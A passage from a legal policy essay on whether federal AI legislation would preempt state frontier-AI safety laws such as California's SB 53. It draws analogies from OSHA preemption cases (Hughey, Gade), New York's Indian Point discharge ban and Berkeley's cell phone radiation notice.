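Opinion in Congress has since moved toward leaving state laws in place. In September, while the Senate was working on its own framework, ARI (2026) and other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding minimum federal standards that states could add to.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to her announcement on Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,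 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

By December 4 there was a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that these two bills and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, and called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

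If Congress passed this kind of floor, states would not need to reframe their laws. Illinois could keep its audit and openly call it a safety measure. A floor would also avoid the gap in the July bill, the SAFE AI Act. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start, as Hashim and colleagues note, but with a floor the state acts would stay in force in the meantime. Congress would need to write the floor into the text, especially in a licensing bill like Schiff's, because silence would leave room for the field preemption argument from the nuclear cases.

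None of these bills is close to becoming law. Hashim and colleagues count only the SAFE AI Act as bipartisan, with Maloy as its one Republican sponsor. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when bills from the current Congress, including H.R. 9925 and its list of closed subjects, expire and must be reintroduced. A new bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The White House has asked for preemption, so the states cannot assume the floor will survive the negotiations.

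## New Jersey and Illinois hazard laws: one duty with two purposes

If Congress licensed frontier models without saying what happens to state law, judges would have to decide which state duties count as AI safety regulation. That is hard when a duty has more than one purpose. A duty to publish a frontier AI framework, for example, pressures a company to be careful and also informs the public about the company. Courts have faced this difficulty with state laws on hazardous chemicals and waste. Those laws protected both workers and the general public, but only worker safety was largely a federal matter.

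The federal law in these cases was the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act), under which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace safety standards. Section 18 leaves states free to regulate any workplace safety issue that has no federal standard. If there is a standard, a state can submit its own plan to the Secretary of Labor, and once the Secretary approves it, the plan replaces the federal rules in that state. Congress did not clearly specify what happens when a state adds its own rules without an approved plan.

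### New Jersey's two lists

New Jersey's Worker and Community Right to Know Act of 1983 required employers to disclose the hazardous substances at their sites. Legislators declared that people have a right to know the risks they face at work and where they live. They added that fire and police departments need this information to plan for emergencies.

In the first of its two *Hughey* decisions, the Third Circuit (1985), the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, described how the Act worked. The state's environmental department listed substances that may cause cancer and other diseases or otherwise threaten the public. The health department drew up a workplace list, which contained everything on the environmental list, the chemicals OSHA already regulated, and anything else that threatened employees.

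Employers had to complete a survey for each list. They sent the environmental survey to the environmental department and the workplace survey to the health department, with copies of both to the county health department and the local fire and police departments. Any member of the public could get either survey by asking in writing.

Employers also had to label containers of hazardous substances. A second rule, known as universal labeling, covered nearly every container at a site, even if the contents were harmless. The label had to give the chemical names and registry numbers of the five main ingredients.

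In 1983, OSHA issued its own Hazard Communication Standard, which at first required only manufacturers to label hazardous chemicals, keep safety data sheets and train their workers. The state Chamber of Commerce, chemical companies and fragrance makers argued that the federal law and this standard displaced the whole New Jersey Act. The trial judge largely agreed with respect to manufacturers, and barred the state from enforcing any of the Act against them until it had an approved plan.

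### How the Third Circuit divided the Act

The Third Circuit reversed much of that ruling. Judge Gibbons reasoned that OSHA has authority only over worker safety, so its standards cannot displace state laws about anything else. The court therefore asked whether each section of the Act was mainly about worker safety. It left the labels for environmental hazards to a trial. That trial also covered the universal labels, and the Third Circuit ruled on both in 1989. The two decisions had the following results for manufacturers.

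| Duty | Whom the court thought it mainly served | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace survey | Workers | Fell |
| Environmental survey | Public health and safety agencies, residents | Survived |
| Hazard labels for substances only on the workplace list | Workers | Fell |
| Hazard labels for substances on the environmental list | Firefighters, police, residents | Survived |
| Universal labels | Firefighters, police, residents | Survived |

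The workplace survey is the most instructive of these for AI. Fire and police departments received copies, and the court accepted that this suggested a purpose beyond worker safety. But a substance listed on the workplace list and not the environmental one was there because it threatened workers. The court concluded that the survey's "primary purpose" was occupational safety, so federal law preempted it despite the copies sent to public agencies. Federal law also preempted the duties to keep workplace surveys on file and show them to employees.

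The fragrance makers argued that the Act was only about workplaces, since New Jersey paid for the program by charging employers. The court rejected this argument, and Judge Gibbons thought the charge was just a logical way to fund a law with a broad public purpose. The court also listed the sections that clearly raised no preemption problem, including the ban on firing or penalizing employees who use their rights under the Act.

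The court could still have struck down the remaining sections if they depended on the ones it removed. Whether a court can cut out part of a state law depends on that state's law, and New Jersey presumes that it can. Judge Gibbons noted that New Jersey courts had refused to cut out an invalid exception, because the law would then apply to people whom the legislature had deliberately spared. They were much more willing to cut out one duty from a broad program, because that only made the program somewhat smaller. The Right to Know Act still informed residents and firefighters without the workplace surveys, so the court left the rest of it in force.

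### The label that survived

The trial examined whether New Jersey's labels would interfere with OSHA's. The companies' experts testified that workers would be overwhelmed by chemical names or would not know which label was about their own safety. The state's experts disagreed, and the trial judge found them more persuasive. Containers already carried product numbers, disposal instructions and other information, so workers had to learn to find the OSHA label anyway. An employer could also draw a box around the New Jersey information.

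The Third Circuit upheld that finding in 1989 in *New Jersey Chamber of Commerce v. Robert E. Hughey* (Justia). The 1985 panel had treated universal labels as information for firefighters, police and the community. Judge Becker's 1989 opinion conceded that the rule could reasonably be read as serving workers too, since it gave employees access to some of the information. The 1985 panel had not acknowledged both purposes or explained what happens to a rule that has two, but a later panel of the same court could not overrule it.

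Universal labeling survived partly because nobody had answered the hardest question about it. Its breadth probably helped too, because a rule that makes employers label a drum of water is difficult to describe as a rule about dangers to workers. Becker also thought that if firefighters needed to know which drums held water, they surely needed to know which held a workplace hazard. Drums holding workplace hazards therefore kept their universal labels even though the separate hazard label had been struck down. The two labels had almost the same contents, according to Justia's text of the opinion, so New Jersey kept most of the information.

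### Illinois's licenses for hazardous waste workers

Illinois passed two acts in 1988 that required licenses for people who worked with hazardous waste, one for laborers and one for crane and equipment operators. Applicants had to complete at least 40 hours of training in an approved program inside Illinois, pass a written exam, and take eight hours of refresher training every year. Crane operators also needed 4,000 hours of experience.

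OSHA had its own training rules for this work. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the federal rules also required 40 hours of instruction, but only three days of supervised field experience. The Illinois requirement for crane operators came to about 500 days.

The Illinois acts had two stated aims, "to promote job safety" and "to protect life, limb and property." The legislature also labeled them environmental laws. Before the U.S. Supreme Court, the state's lawyer opened with the danger that hazardous waste work posed to the public and the environment. The public safety aim was not obviously a pretext, since an unskilled crane operator at a waste site can hurt neighbors as well as the crew.

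The trial judge had accepted that reasoning. He thought a state law could stand if it had a legitimate and substantial purpose besides job safety, and he was prepared to uphold the 4,000-hour requirement because more skilled operators cause fewer accidents. He struck down the requirement to train inside Illinois because it did nothing for public safety. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected his approach, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case because other appeals courts, including the Third Circuit in *Hughey*, had read the OSH Act much more narrowly.

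Illinois lost by 5 votes to 4. One of the two main steps in Justice O'Connor's opinion, her explanation of why the OSH Act displaces state rules at all, had only four votes, which makes it a plurality opinion. She argued that section 18 would make little sense if states could add to a federal standard without approval, and that Congress meant employers to face one set of rules, either federal or state. Justice Kennedy agreed with the result but thought section 18 displaced such rules expressly. He worried that the plurality's looser reasoning about Congress's purposes would let judges find conflicts too easily.

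Kennedy did join the part about laws with two aims, so that rule has a majority. A state law that "directly, substantially, and specifically regulates occupational safety and health" is an occupational safety standard, even if it also has another purpose. O'Connor explained that courts must consider a law's effect as well as its purpose. Otherwise, a state could enact stricter workplace rules simply by announcing another reason for them. Under this rule, a court can hold the Illinois training requirements preempted even if the state's public safety aim was genuine.

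The majority made an exception for generally applicable laws, such as traffic and fire safety rules. A speed limit protects truck drivers at work, but it applies to them as members of the public. The majority also rejected Illinois's claim that a license only sets a condition for getting a job and does not regulate the job itself (FindLaw's text of the opinion). Under that theory, OSHA's own training certificates would not count as safety standards. The Court did not say which provisions of the acts would be preempted.

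Justice Souter dissented, joined by Justices Blackmun, Stevens and Thomas. He began from the presumption that states keep their traditional powers unless Congress clearly takes them away, and he did not find section 18 clear enough. The section lets a state replace the federal rules if the Secretary approves its plan, but in his view that does not imply that a state may never add to them. He would have found preemption only if an employer could not obey both laws. A company can give a crane operator both three days of federal training and 500 days of experience, so the Illinois requirement would have had a good chance of surviving under his approach.

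Souter therefore disagreed about whether states can add to federal safety standards, a question that comes before that of the two aims. If states can, they do not need an aim other than safety.

### Whether the New Jersey split survives *Gade*

After *Gade*, the Third Circuit's test is no longer valid. A court cannot save a state safety rule from preemption just by finding that its main purpose lies outside the workplace. It must also look at the rule's effect. But the Supreme Court did not review the New Jersey Act itself, and much of the Third Circuit's split of the Act may still be right.

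The environmental survey seems safe from preemption. It requires employers to tell the state which chemicals are on site and does not directly change how anyone handles them. Universal labeling is more doubtful, and either side could win. Employers attach the labels inside workplaces, workers see them every day, and OSHA has its own labeling rule. The state could answer that a label with a chemical name gives no warning or instructions, and that a rule covering water does not "specifically" regulate worker safety.

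New Jersey has kept the split. In November 1989, months after the second *Hughey* decision, the state added a subchapter on labels at private employers to its *Worker and Community Right to Know Act Rules*. Under state guidance, private employers must label every container with its five main ingredients, hazardous or not. As of November 2024, *N.J. Admin. Code § 8:59-11.2* exempted private employers from the Act's workplace requirements because of preemption, but still required them to submit the community survey and label all their containers. In March 2026, the MEL Safety Institute's *Chemical Labeling Requirements* still described the Act as covering both public and private employers.

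This history is weaker evidence than a court ruling, because no appeals court seems to have tested the labels against *Gade* and companies may find labels cheaper than a lawsuit. But it shows that a law divided by audience can keep working for decades.

The most useful later decision is the Second Circuit's *Steel Institute of New York v. City of New York* (2013), in which construction companies challenged New York City's rules on the design, inspection and operation of cranes. OSHA also had crane standards. The court found that the city's rules protected workers directly and substantially, so *Gade* would normally have displaced them. But the court upheld the rules as generally applicable laws.

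The court gave several reasons. The rules bound owners and anyone else in charge of a crane, and they did not conflict with OSHA's. They also left out cranes used in industrial yards, where an accident would mostly endanger workers. In a crowded city, a falling crane can hit people in the street or in their homes. By the city's count, hoisting equipment failures from 2004 through 2009 injured 27 members of the public and 15 workers, but killed eight workers and one member of the public. A court more focused on deaths could have seen these as mainly workplace rules.

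The Second Circuit decided that the rules had the "aim and primary effect" of protecting the public. This test resembles the Third Circuit's older one but adds effect to purpose. New Jersey could use the case to defend its universal labels, which help firefighters and neighbors. But New Jersey's rule applies to employers at their own facilities, a kind of setting that New York had partly excluded.

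OSHA also supported the city. When it revised its crane standards in 2010, it said the new standards would not displace local building codes that protect the public and do not conflict with the standards. The court gave this statement some weight. A state defending an AI law might not have similar support, because an agency in charge of frontier AI that wanted a single national standard could tell the court that federal rules displace the state law.

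### A framework published "for public information"

Suppose Congress created federal licenses for frontier models, and courts found that the licensing scheme implicitly preempted state regulation of their safety. Suppose California then reenacted its framework requirement with the same ten required topics, adding only an opening line that said developers must publish frameworks "for public information." California would only have relabelled the requirement, and it would probably lose under both the New Jersey and the Illinois approach.

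In the *Hughey* decisions, New Jersey kept its disclosure duties where the audience was the public, because the OSH Act protects only workers and so left residents' safety outside federal control. California's disclosures are also for the public, but *Hughey* may not protect them, because a federal field of frontier AI safety would presumably cover everyone's safety. A Sacramento resident who reads a framework to find out how a company keeps its model from helping with a bioweapon would be reading about the subject that Congress took over. Labeling the disclosure "for public information" would not give it a purpose other than safety.

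California would need to show that the public has some other use for the document. Hospitals do have an interest in comparing AI suppliers, but that is hard to call the primary purpose of a document about dangerous capabilities and unreleased model weights. The workplace survey was also useful to the public, but it was still preempted.

A court would also have trouble dividing a frontier AI framework as the Third Circuit divided the New Jersey Act. That act had two lists and two surveys, so a judge could remove one survey and leave the other in effect. The framework is a single document about one kind of risk, and SB 53's severability clause cannot turn half of it into a consumer document. A legislature that wanted part of its law to survive preemption would do better to write two duties from the start, one requiring a catastrophic risk framework and the other a product sheet with the facts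 customers need.

A more ambitious redesign, modeled on the universal labels, would require every company that sells AI to a state's residents to publish the same basic facts about every model, including who tested it, what faults they found and how the company handles security problems. The rule would cover a spelling checker as well as a frontier model, so it would be harder to describe as regulation of catastrophic risk. The largest developers would still have to disclose some of what they now put in their transparency reports.

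But this would work less well for AI than it did for chemicals. A firefighter who reads the name of a chemical on a drum can look up how dangerous it is. A list of a model's testers and known faults would not show how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to refuse to release it, which is among the most important things in a framework. The redesigned rule would also require paperwork from many small companies whose products nobody is worried about.

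*Gade* sets a harder test for the state, because California could prove that it sincerely cares about public information and still lose if the framework duty directly, substantially and specifically regulates frontier AI safety. The duty is certainly specific, since it applies only to large frontier developers and only to catastrophic risk.

California's best argument would be that a disclosure law does not regulate safety directly. Illinois told crane operators how much experience they needed, whereas a disclosure law lets a company build its model as it likes and then describe what it did. But SB 53 also makes developers follow what they publish. If a company promised to keep model weights on isolated servers and then moved them somewhere less secure, California could penalize it for the move, which is fairly direct regulation of safety. *Hughey* would not help California much either, because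 the Third Circuit treated even disclosure as safety regulation when it served to warn workers about hazards.

It is less clear whether the effect is substantial. Because a developer can comply with a vague framework, California could argue that its law has little effect on how safely companies develop AI. A court might accept that argument, but it would be awkward for California to make it about its main AI safety law.

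A narrower duty would be more likely to survive preemption. If federal licensing required developers to file a safety plan, a state could require them to publish a redacted copy. The state would not decide the plan's contents or punish a company for departing from it, so the duty would affect safety only indirectly. If a company misled customers by publishing a plan it was not following, the state could still sue under its ordinary law against deceptive business practices, which is generally applicable, like the traffic rules in *Gade*.

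The public would then keep much of the information, but the state could no longer decide what a framework must cover or impose frontier-specific penalties on companies that ignore theirs. The duty would also depend on federal law. If Congress required no safety plan, companies would have nothing to publish, and if it made the plans confidential, the state rule would be preempted because a company could not obey both laws.

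The crane case is less useful to a state than it may seem. Incident reporting could fit the case's reasoning if a state required all businesses to report serious thefts of valuable software, since a stolen frontier model would be just one example. The framework duty is harder to fit, because it applies to companies as frontier developers and hardly any other business has catastrophic risk thresholds to publish.

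### Approved state plans and other differences

These comparisons have limits, because *Gade* interpreted the OSH Act, under which federal law displaces state rules one issue at a time. New Jersey, for example, could at first enforce its workplace duties outside manufacturing because OSHA's standard did not yet apply there. If federal law instead implicitly preempted the whole field of AI safety, it could displace a state framework that covered only loss of control, even if the federal regulator had written rules on bioweapons but none on loss of control.

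In another way, the OSH Act was worse for the states than a federal AI law might be, because it included a system for approving state plans, on which Justice O'Connor relied heavily. About half the states had an approved plan in 1992, and Illinois could have applied for one. The Secretary could approve stricter rules affecting interstate commerce only if compelling local conditions required them and they did not unduly burden that commerce. Illinois would have avoided those conditions if it could have added rules without approval. An AI statute with no approval process would not support that argument, and a court might then find Souter's presumption in favor of state law more persuasive when deciding whether Congress had taken over the field.

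Once a court found an implied safety field, though, the rule about two aims would probably carry over. O'Connor took the idea of looking at both purpose and effect from *English v. General Electric* (1990), a case about a nuclear worker. The nuclear purpose test also already has a similar limit. In a footnote to her opinion, she wrote that she could just as easily have described the case as field preemption.

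Congress could avoid much of this by copying the OSH Act's state plan system. Illinois could then submit its audit requirement to a federal AI agency and defend it openly as a safety rule. The state would have to accept federal conditions, and if the agency withdrew approval, as the Secretary of Labor can for state plans, the requirement would stop applying.

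## New York's Indian Point law: an economic aim in the nuclear safety field

The rule in *Gade*, that courts look at a law's effect as well as its purpose, came partly from nuclear law. In 2023 New York legislators passed the Indian Point law with an economic purpose written into its text. In September 2025 the federal district judge Kenneth Karas accepted in *Order & Opinion* that the purpose was economic, though he found it a close call. He still struck the law down because of its effect on how a company disposes of radioactive water.

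### The water and the two bills

Indian Point is a nuclear power plant on the Hudson River, about 25 miles north of New York City. Its last reactor shut down in 2021, and the company Holtec is now dismantling the plant. Holtec has to dispose of about 1.3 million gallons of treated water from the pools that held spent fuel, according to the State of New York's *Answer and Counterclaim* (2024). The water still contains tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is impractical to remove. The plant released millions of gallons of such water into the river while it operated. The estimated radiation exposure from its liquid releases is about one-thousandth of the safety limit.

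After Holtec announced that it would release the remaining water, State Senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill in February 2023 to ban radioactive discharges into any of the state's waters. The main section of the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2023), was headed "Prohibition against radiological pollution." Harckham's memo in support mentioned the drinking water of over 100,000 New Yorkers, a possible health risk and the threat to property values.

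In May, Harckham and Assembly Member Dana Levenberg introduced a narrower pair of bills, and Governor Hochul signed the ban into law on August 18. Its one-sentence operative section, the New York State Senate's *Unlawful discharges* (2023), forbids anyone to discharge "any radiological substance into the Hudson River" in connection with decommissioning a nuclear power plant. The section begins "To the extent not subject to preemption by federal law," and SB 53 has a similar clause.

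The legislature's four findings are all about the economy. It found that such discharges cause economic harm to the state and its residents, and that river communities were worried about real estate values and development. It also found that the plant had brought those communities benefits that made up for this while it was operating, but no longer does, and that other ways of managing the waste would not do the same damage. Harckham's new memo left out drinking water and cited the Hudson Valley's 787,000 private sector jobs.

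In the Senate debate, Harckham said the bill was about economic impact, not health or radiation levels. He acknowledged that federal law preempts the states on health, and said he had based the bill on *Pacific Gas and Electric* and the Atomic Energy Act's clause about state purposes. Levenberg told the Assembly that a discharge would hurt tourism and property values through its "psychological impact on the public."

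The economic harm therefore depended on people's fear of radiation. Holtec argued that this made the economic aim really a safety aim. But a family that cannot sell its house because buyers fear tritium loses money even if the water is harmless. New York's economic interest was arguably strongest if the fear was exaggerated, because the state then had no safety problem to solve.

### How the judge reached his decision

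Holtec sued in April 2024, accusing the state of infringing the federal government's exclusive right to regulate radioactive discharges from nuclear plants (*Complaint*, 2024).

Karas followed a 2023 decision by a federal court in Minnesota and applied both nuclear preemption tests, purpose and effect, so New York had to win on both. The state's purpose matters only if its law regulates an activity that the Atomic Energy Act reserves to the federal government. A law with a "direct and substantial effect" on a plant operator's safety decisions is preempted whether or not it regulates such an activity.

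Judge Karas first compared the ban's wording with the reserved activities, which include operating a plant, dumping nuclear waste in the ocean or sea, and disposing of nuclear material in ways that require a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He decided that the Hudson is neither an ocean nor a sea, and Holtec did not answer the state's argument that a closed plant is no longer operating. But a ban on discharging "any radiological substance" clearly overlaps with federal licensing of disposal, so Karas concluded that he could examine why the legislature had acted.

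New York won that part. Karas refused to hold the February bill against the state, because the legislature had not passed it and the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Pacific Gas and Electric*. He also distinguished Vermont's case, in which one legislator had proposed finding "another word for safety," because New York's sponsors had openly explained which purposes they thought federal law allowed. The sponsors admitted that the economic harm was tied to public fear, but Karas did not think this made safety their main purpose.

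The state lost because Karas held that the ban would have a direct and substantial effect on decisions about radiological safety. It would stop Holtec from using a disposal method that federal regulators accept. The company would have to investigate the alternatives, choose one, make sure it met NRC rules and carry it out. The alternatives were letting the water evaporate, storing it in vented tanks, or mixing it with clay and sending it away by truck or train. Karas treated Holtec's suit as a challenge to the ban itself, not just to its use against Holtec, so the preemption clause that opens the ban did not save it.

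### The state's best arguments and the appeal

New York argued that the court should consider only the purpose stated in the law. Justice Gorsuch's lead opinion in *Virginia Uranium* gives this argument some support. The state also argued that purpose matters only when a law enters "core federal powers," such as control over building or running a plant. It argued that those powers do not include control over disposing of leftover water at a closed plant.

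Karas answered that uranium mining is not among the activities reserved to the federal government, while the disposal of licensed nuclear material is. He took from *Virginia Uranium* only the point that a court may look into purpose when a state regulates a reserved activity. Even if New York had won this argument completely, its law would still have failed, because New York won on the question of purpose anyway and the effect test applies whatever the purpose.

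The state's argument about effect therefore seems more important. New York said Holtec had not shown that the ban would affect nuclear safety or that any alternative was unsafe. If every option exposes people to a tiny fraction of the limit, switching between them hardly changes anyone's safety. Karas replied that the test concerns the effect on *decisions* about safety levels, not on safety itself. He also pointed out that the state's evidence, a table of doses from the plant's 2023 releases, could not establish that trucking or evaporating the water would be safe.

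Karas's reading fits the Supreme Court's words in *English v. General Electric*, but it makes the effect test easy to meet. Almost any state rule that changed how a company handles radioactive material would affect a decision of this kind. The result is also hard to reconcile with the Atomic Energy Act's clause about state purposes, since Karas had just declined to find that safety was New York's main purpose. In Vermont's case, a judge on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit wrote separately to complain that the result followed more from a phrase in earlier opinions, "grounded in safety concerns," than from the text of the Act. But the Second Circuit cannot overrule *English*, so New York probably needs that court to read the effect test more narrowly than Karas did.

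New York appealed to the Second Circuit in October 2025, as Goldberg (2025) reported in *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*. Engineering News-Record's *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict* reported that the judges had not heard oral argument by late June 2026. No decision seems to have followed by early December. The outcome matters for AI because the same court would hear an appeal from a federal court in New York about the RAISE Act. For now, the trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

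### What a trigger reveals

A law's trigger is the fact that makes its duties apply. In New York's law, the trigger was the discharge of a radiological substance from a nuclear plant being dismantled. The law covered only this hazard, which the NRC regulates, whereas a law about tourism and house prices could have covered anything in the river that deters visitors and buyers, including sewage and chemical waste. A judge could therefore identify the law's subject from its operative sentence, whatever the findings said.

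But the trigger showed only what the law covered, not why the legislature passed it. A legislature can sincerely address one economic problem at a time. Karas did not treat the narrow wording as proof of pretext, and it only allowed him to ask about the law's purpose.

A neutral trigger might therefore not have saved New York's law. If the state had banned all industrial discharges along that stretch of the Hudson, Holtec would have lost the same disposal method, and Karas could still have found a direct and substantial effect. One of the decisions he relied on, *Boldt v. Northern States Power* (2016), involved a state disability discrimination law that applied to employers in general. A worker claimed that a nuclear plant had discriminated against him because it regarded him as an alcoholic. A federal court in Minnesota held the law preempted in that situation because federal law required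 the plant to ensure that people with unescorted access were reliable and did not abuse substances.

A general law does keep more of its effect when federal law preempts it in one field. The discrimination law could still protect workers in other businesses, whereas New York's ban had no use outside nuclear plants.

Massachusetts may provide another test. Holtec also owns the closed Pilgrim plant there, and in September 2026 it lost an appeal over its plan to release radioactive water into Cape Cod Bay, as Barnes (2026) reported in *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*. Haeffner (2026), in *MassDEP Blocks Holtec's Plan to Discharge Industrial Wastewater into Cape Cod Bay*, described the water as treated industrial wastewater. If the state relied on a rule that covers all industrial wastewater, the rule's trigger would be more neutral than New York's. But the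 rule would still take away a disposal method, and Cape Cod Bay is much easier to call part of the sea than the Hudson is.

### The triggers in SB 53

The main duties in SB 53 depend on the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident." Suppose Congress licensed frontier models but protected state laws passed for purposes other than safety, and courts found an implied safety field. California would have a very hard time arguing that a duty to describe how a company manages catastrophic risk lies outside that field. Under a listed-subject clause like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, a court could decide the case solely on what triggers the duty.

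SB 53 would also do worse than New York's law if a court examined its purpose, because its findings discuss safety at length. The judge thought the New York case was close even though that law's findings did not mention safety.

California would have a better argument than New York about its law's effect. New York forbade a disposal method that federal regulators accept, while SB 53 does not forbid any way of training, securing or releasing a model. A company that reports stolen model weights, for example, does not have to change how it stores them. The incident reporting duty could therefore pass the effect test that New York failed, but still be preempted because of its purpose. The framework duty is easier to challenge on effect, because developers must follow the frameworks they publish. A developer could compare that obligation to the steps Holtec would have had to take to find another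 disposal method.

California could try to fix this by replacing the triggers. Whether that would redesign the law or only relabel it depends mostly on whether the same events would still trigger the duties. If legislators replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe economic risk" but kept the definition, they would only be relabelling the law, because the same few companies would publish the same document about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

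A more serious attempt would drop deaths and injuries from California's existing definition and keep only the economic half, property damage. The law might then miss an engineered disease that killed thousands of people but damaged very little property. A judge could still recognize the law's subject from the kinds of incident the definition lists, so California would have weakened its law without gaining much protection from preemption.

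To really redesign the law, legislators would have to start from the economic loss. They could require any company that sells software or online services to report a failure that costs businesses in the state more than, say, $10 million, whatever its cause. The law would apply to a payment processor with a faulty update as well as to an AI developer whose model shut down a hospital's computers. It would be much easier to defend as economic regulation, and reporting a failure afterward would probably have little direct effect on safety decisions. But like the customer notice imagined earlier for Illinois, it would not cover deception in the laboratory.

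New York also had an economic tool at Indian Point that depended on how much money was in the trust funds for the plant's cleanup. Before Holtec took over the plant, the state negotiated minimum balances for these funds, and its utility regulator made the agreement part of the order approving the sale. An NRC regulation leaves states room to regulate this kind of funding, as New York pointed out in its answer. The funding requirement does not restrict where Holtec puts the water.

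Federal law can preempt state financial rules too. Vermont had required payments into a clean energy fund as a condition of building a storage facility for spent nuclear fuel. A federal appeals court reasoned in 2012 that this condition could deter a utility from building the facility, and so could directly and substantially affect safety decisions.

A state could apply the idea to AI by requiring all large companies that do business there to have enough insurance or reserves to pay residents they harm. AI developers would then have a financial reason to avoid disasters, although they would not have to publish safety frameworks or report incidents to the state. Insurers might privately ask for some of the same information before covering a developer. But if the state based the required amount on each model's catastrophic risk, it would bring back the trigger it was trying to avoid.

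## Berkeley's cell phone notice: a consumer's right to know

New York's discharge ban failed because it limited what Holtec could do with its water. A notice to customers interferes much less, since the company can keep making and selling the same product. In May 2015, Berkeley, California, required phone shops to tell buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket could expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The city defended the rule as consumer information. Federal law can preempt city ordinances as well as state statutes. Berkeley won in a federal appeals court in 2019 but lost the case in 2020, after the federal regulator objected to the notice.

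### The federal limit and the notice

Phones emit radio-frequency (RF) energy, which can heat human tissue at high levels. Scientists have not established whether lower levels cause other harm. Since 1996, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has limited how much of this energy the body may absorb from any phone sold in the United States. For most of the body, the limit is 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over any one gram of tissue.

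The FCC is not a health agency, so it adapted its limit from the standards of expert bodies after consulting federal health and safety agencies. It set the limit about 50 times below the level at which laboratory animals had shown harmful effects. It does not require a company whose phone is under the limit to reduce exposure further.

Testers generally measured exposure from body-worn phones at 10 to 15 millimeters from the body, because people in the 1990s tended to carry them in holsters or belt clips. A phone pressed against the skin could therefore exceed the exposure limit. The FCC did not think this made the phone unsafe, given the limit's large safety margin, but it did require manufacturers to state the minimum distance in the user manual. Apple's manual for the iPhone 3G, for example, warned that exposure might exceed the guidelines if the phone was less than 15 millimeters from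 the body, such as in a pocket.

Berkeley's city council found that most people now carried phones in pockets and did not know about this advice, which was often buried in fine print. A survey in the court record supported the finding that most people did not know about it. The council said it wanted to give consumers the information they needed to make their own choices about exposure. It also mentioned safety in its findings, suggesting that some buyers might change their habits to protect themselves and their children.

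The final notice told buyers in three sentences that the federal government sets exposure guidelines for phones "to assure safety," that they might exceed those guidelines by carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra, and that the manual explained how to use the phone safely. A shop could meet the requirement with one letter-sized poster or a smaller handout, and could add its own comments if it kept them separate.

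### The sentence about children

The original notice had one more sentence, "The potential risk is greater for children." CTIA, a trade association whose members include AT&T, Verizon, Samsung and Apple (Law360, 2020), sued the city. It argued that federal law preempted the ordinance and that forcing shops to deliver the city's message violated the First Amendment.

Later in 2015, federal district judge Edward Chen ruled that federal law probably preempted the sentence about children, and he temporarily blocked the ordinance, Courthouse News reported. The FCC has no stricter limit for children, so a parent reading the sentence could reasonably conclude that a phone within the federal limit might still be too risky for a child. The rest of the notice mostly repeated what manufacturers already had to put in their manuals.

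Berkeley passed the ordinance again in December with the same stated purpose, but removed that sentence from the notice shops had to give buyers. With the sentence gone, Chen lifted the block.

### Compelled commercial speech and the *Zauderer* test

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. When a law requires a business to give its customers a message about what it sells, lawyers call the message compelled commercial speech. Courts usually judge such laws by a fairly lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case.

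Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs, because a business has only a minimal interest in withholding a fact about its own services. If Ohio had instead banned a truthful advertisement, the ban would have faced a stricter test, which requires a restriction to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

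The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld Berkeley's notice in 2017. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after ruling against California's required notices at pregnancy clinics in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). In 2019, the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to Berkeley's notice. It now read the test to mean that a required disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial," must relate to the product or service the business provides, must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and must not be unduly burdensome.

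CTIA argued that the lenient test applied only to disclosures that prevent deception, as in Zauderer. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, as several other appeals courts had. It held that the government's interest in public health and safety, which supported Berkeley's notice, was enough. The court did not require proof that phones were dangerous, because the FCC had known there was none when it chose a cautious limit and required manuals to explain it.

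The notice survived the speech challenge because of a safety interest, even though Berkeley had presented it as a matter of consumer choice. The court left room for other substantial interests but said that satisfying consumers' curiosity would not be enough. A state defending an AI disclosure law against a speech challenge would naturally want to argue that the disclosure protects people from harm. But if federal law had taken over AI safety and courts used a purpose test, a developer could cite that argument as evidence that the law was a safety regulation.

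The state could avoid this by relying on a different interest, such as preventing deception or helping businesses choose reliable suppliers. It would then need to require information that serves that interest. For example, a list of past outages would help a business choose a supplier much more than a company's plan for preventing bioweapons attacks would.

The judges disagreed about whether the notice was factual. The majority read it sentence by sentence, found each one "literally true," and thought the opening was reassuring. CTIA had offered no evidence that the notice reduced phone sales, or of how buyers in Berkeley understood it. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought buyers would read the notice as a whole and conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket was unsafe, which Berkeley had not tried to prove. She also warned that people pay less attention to warnings when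 they see too many about tiny risks.

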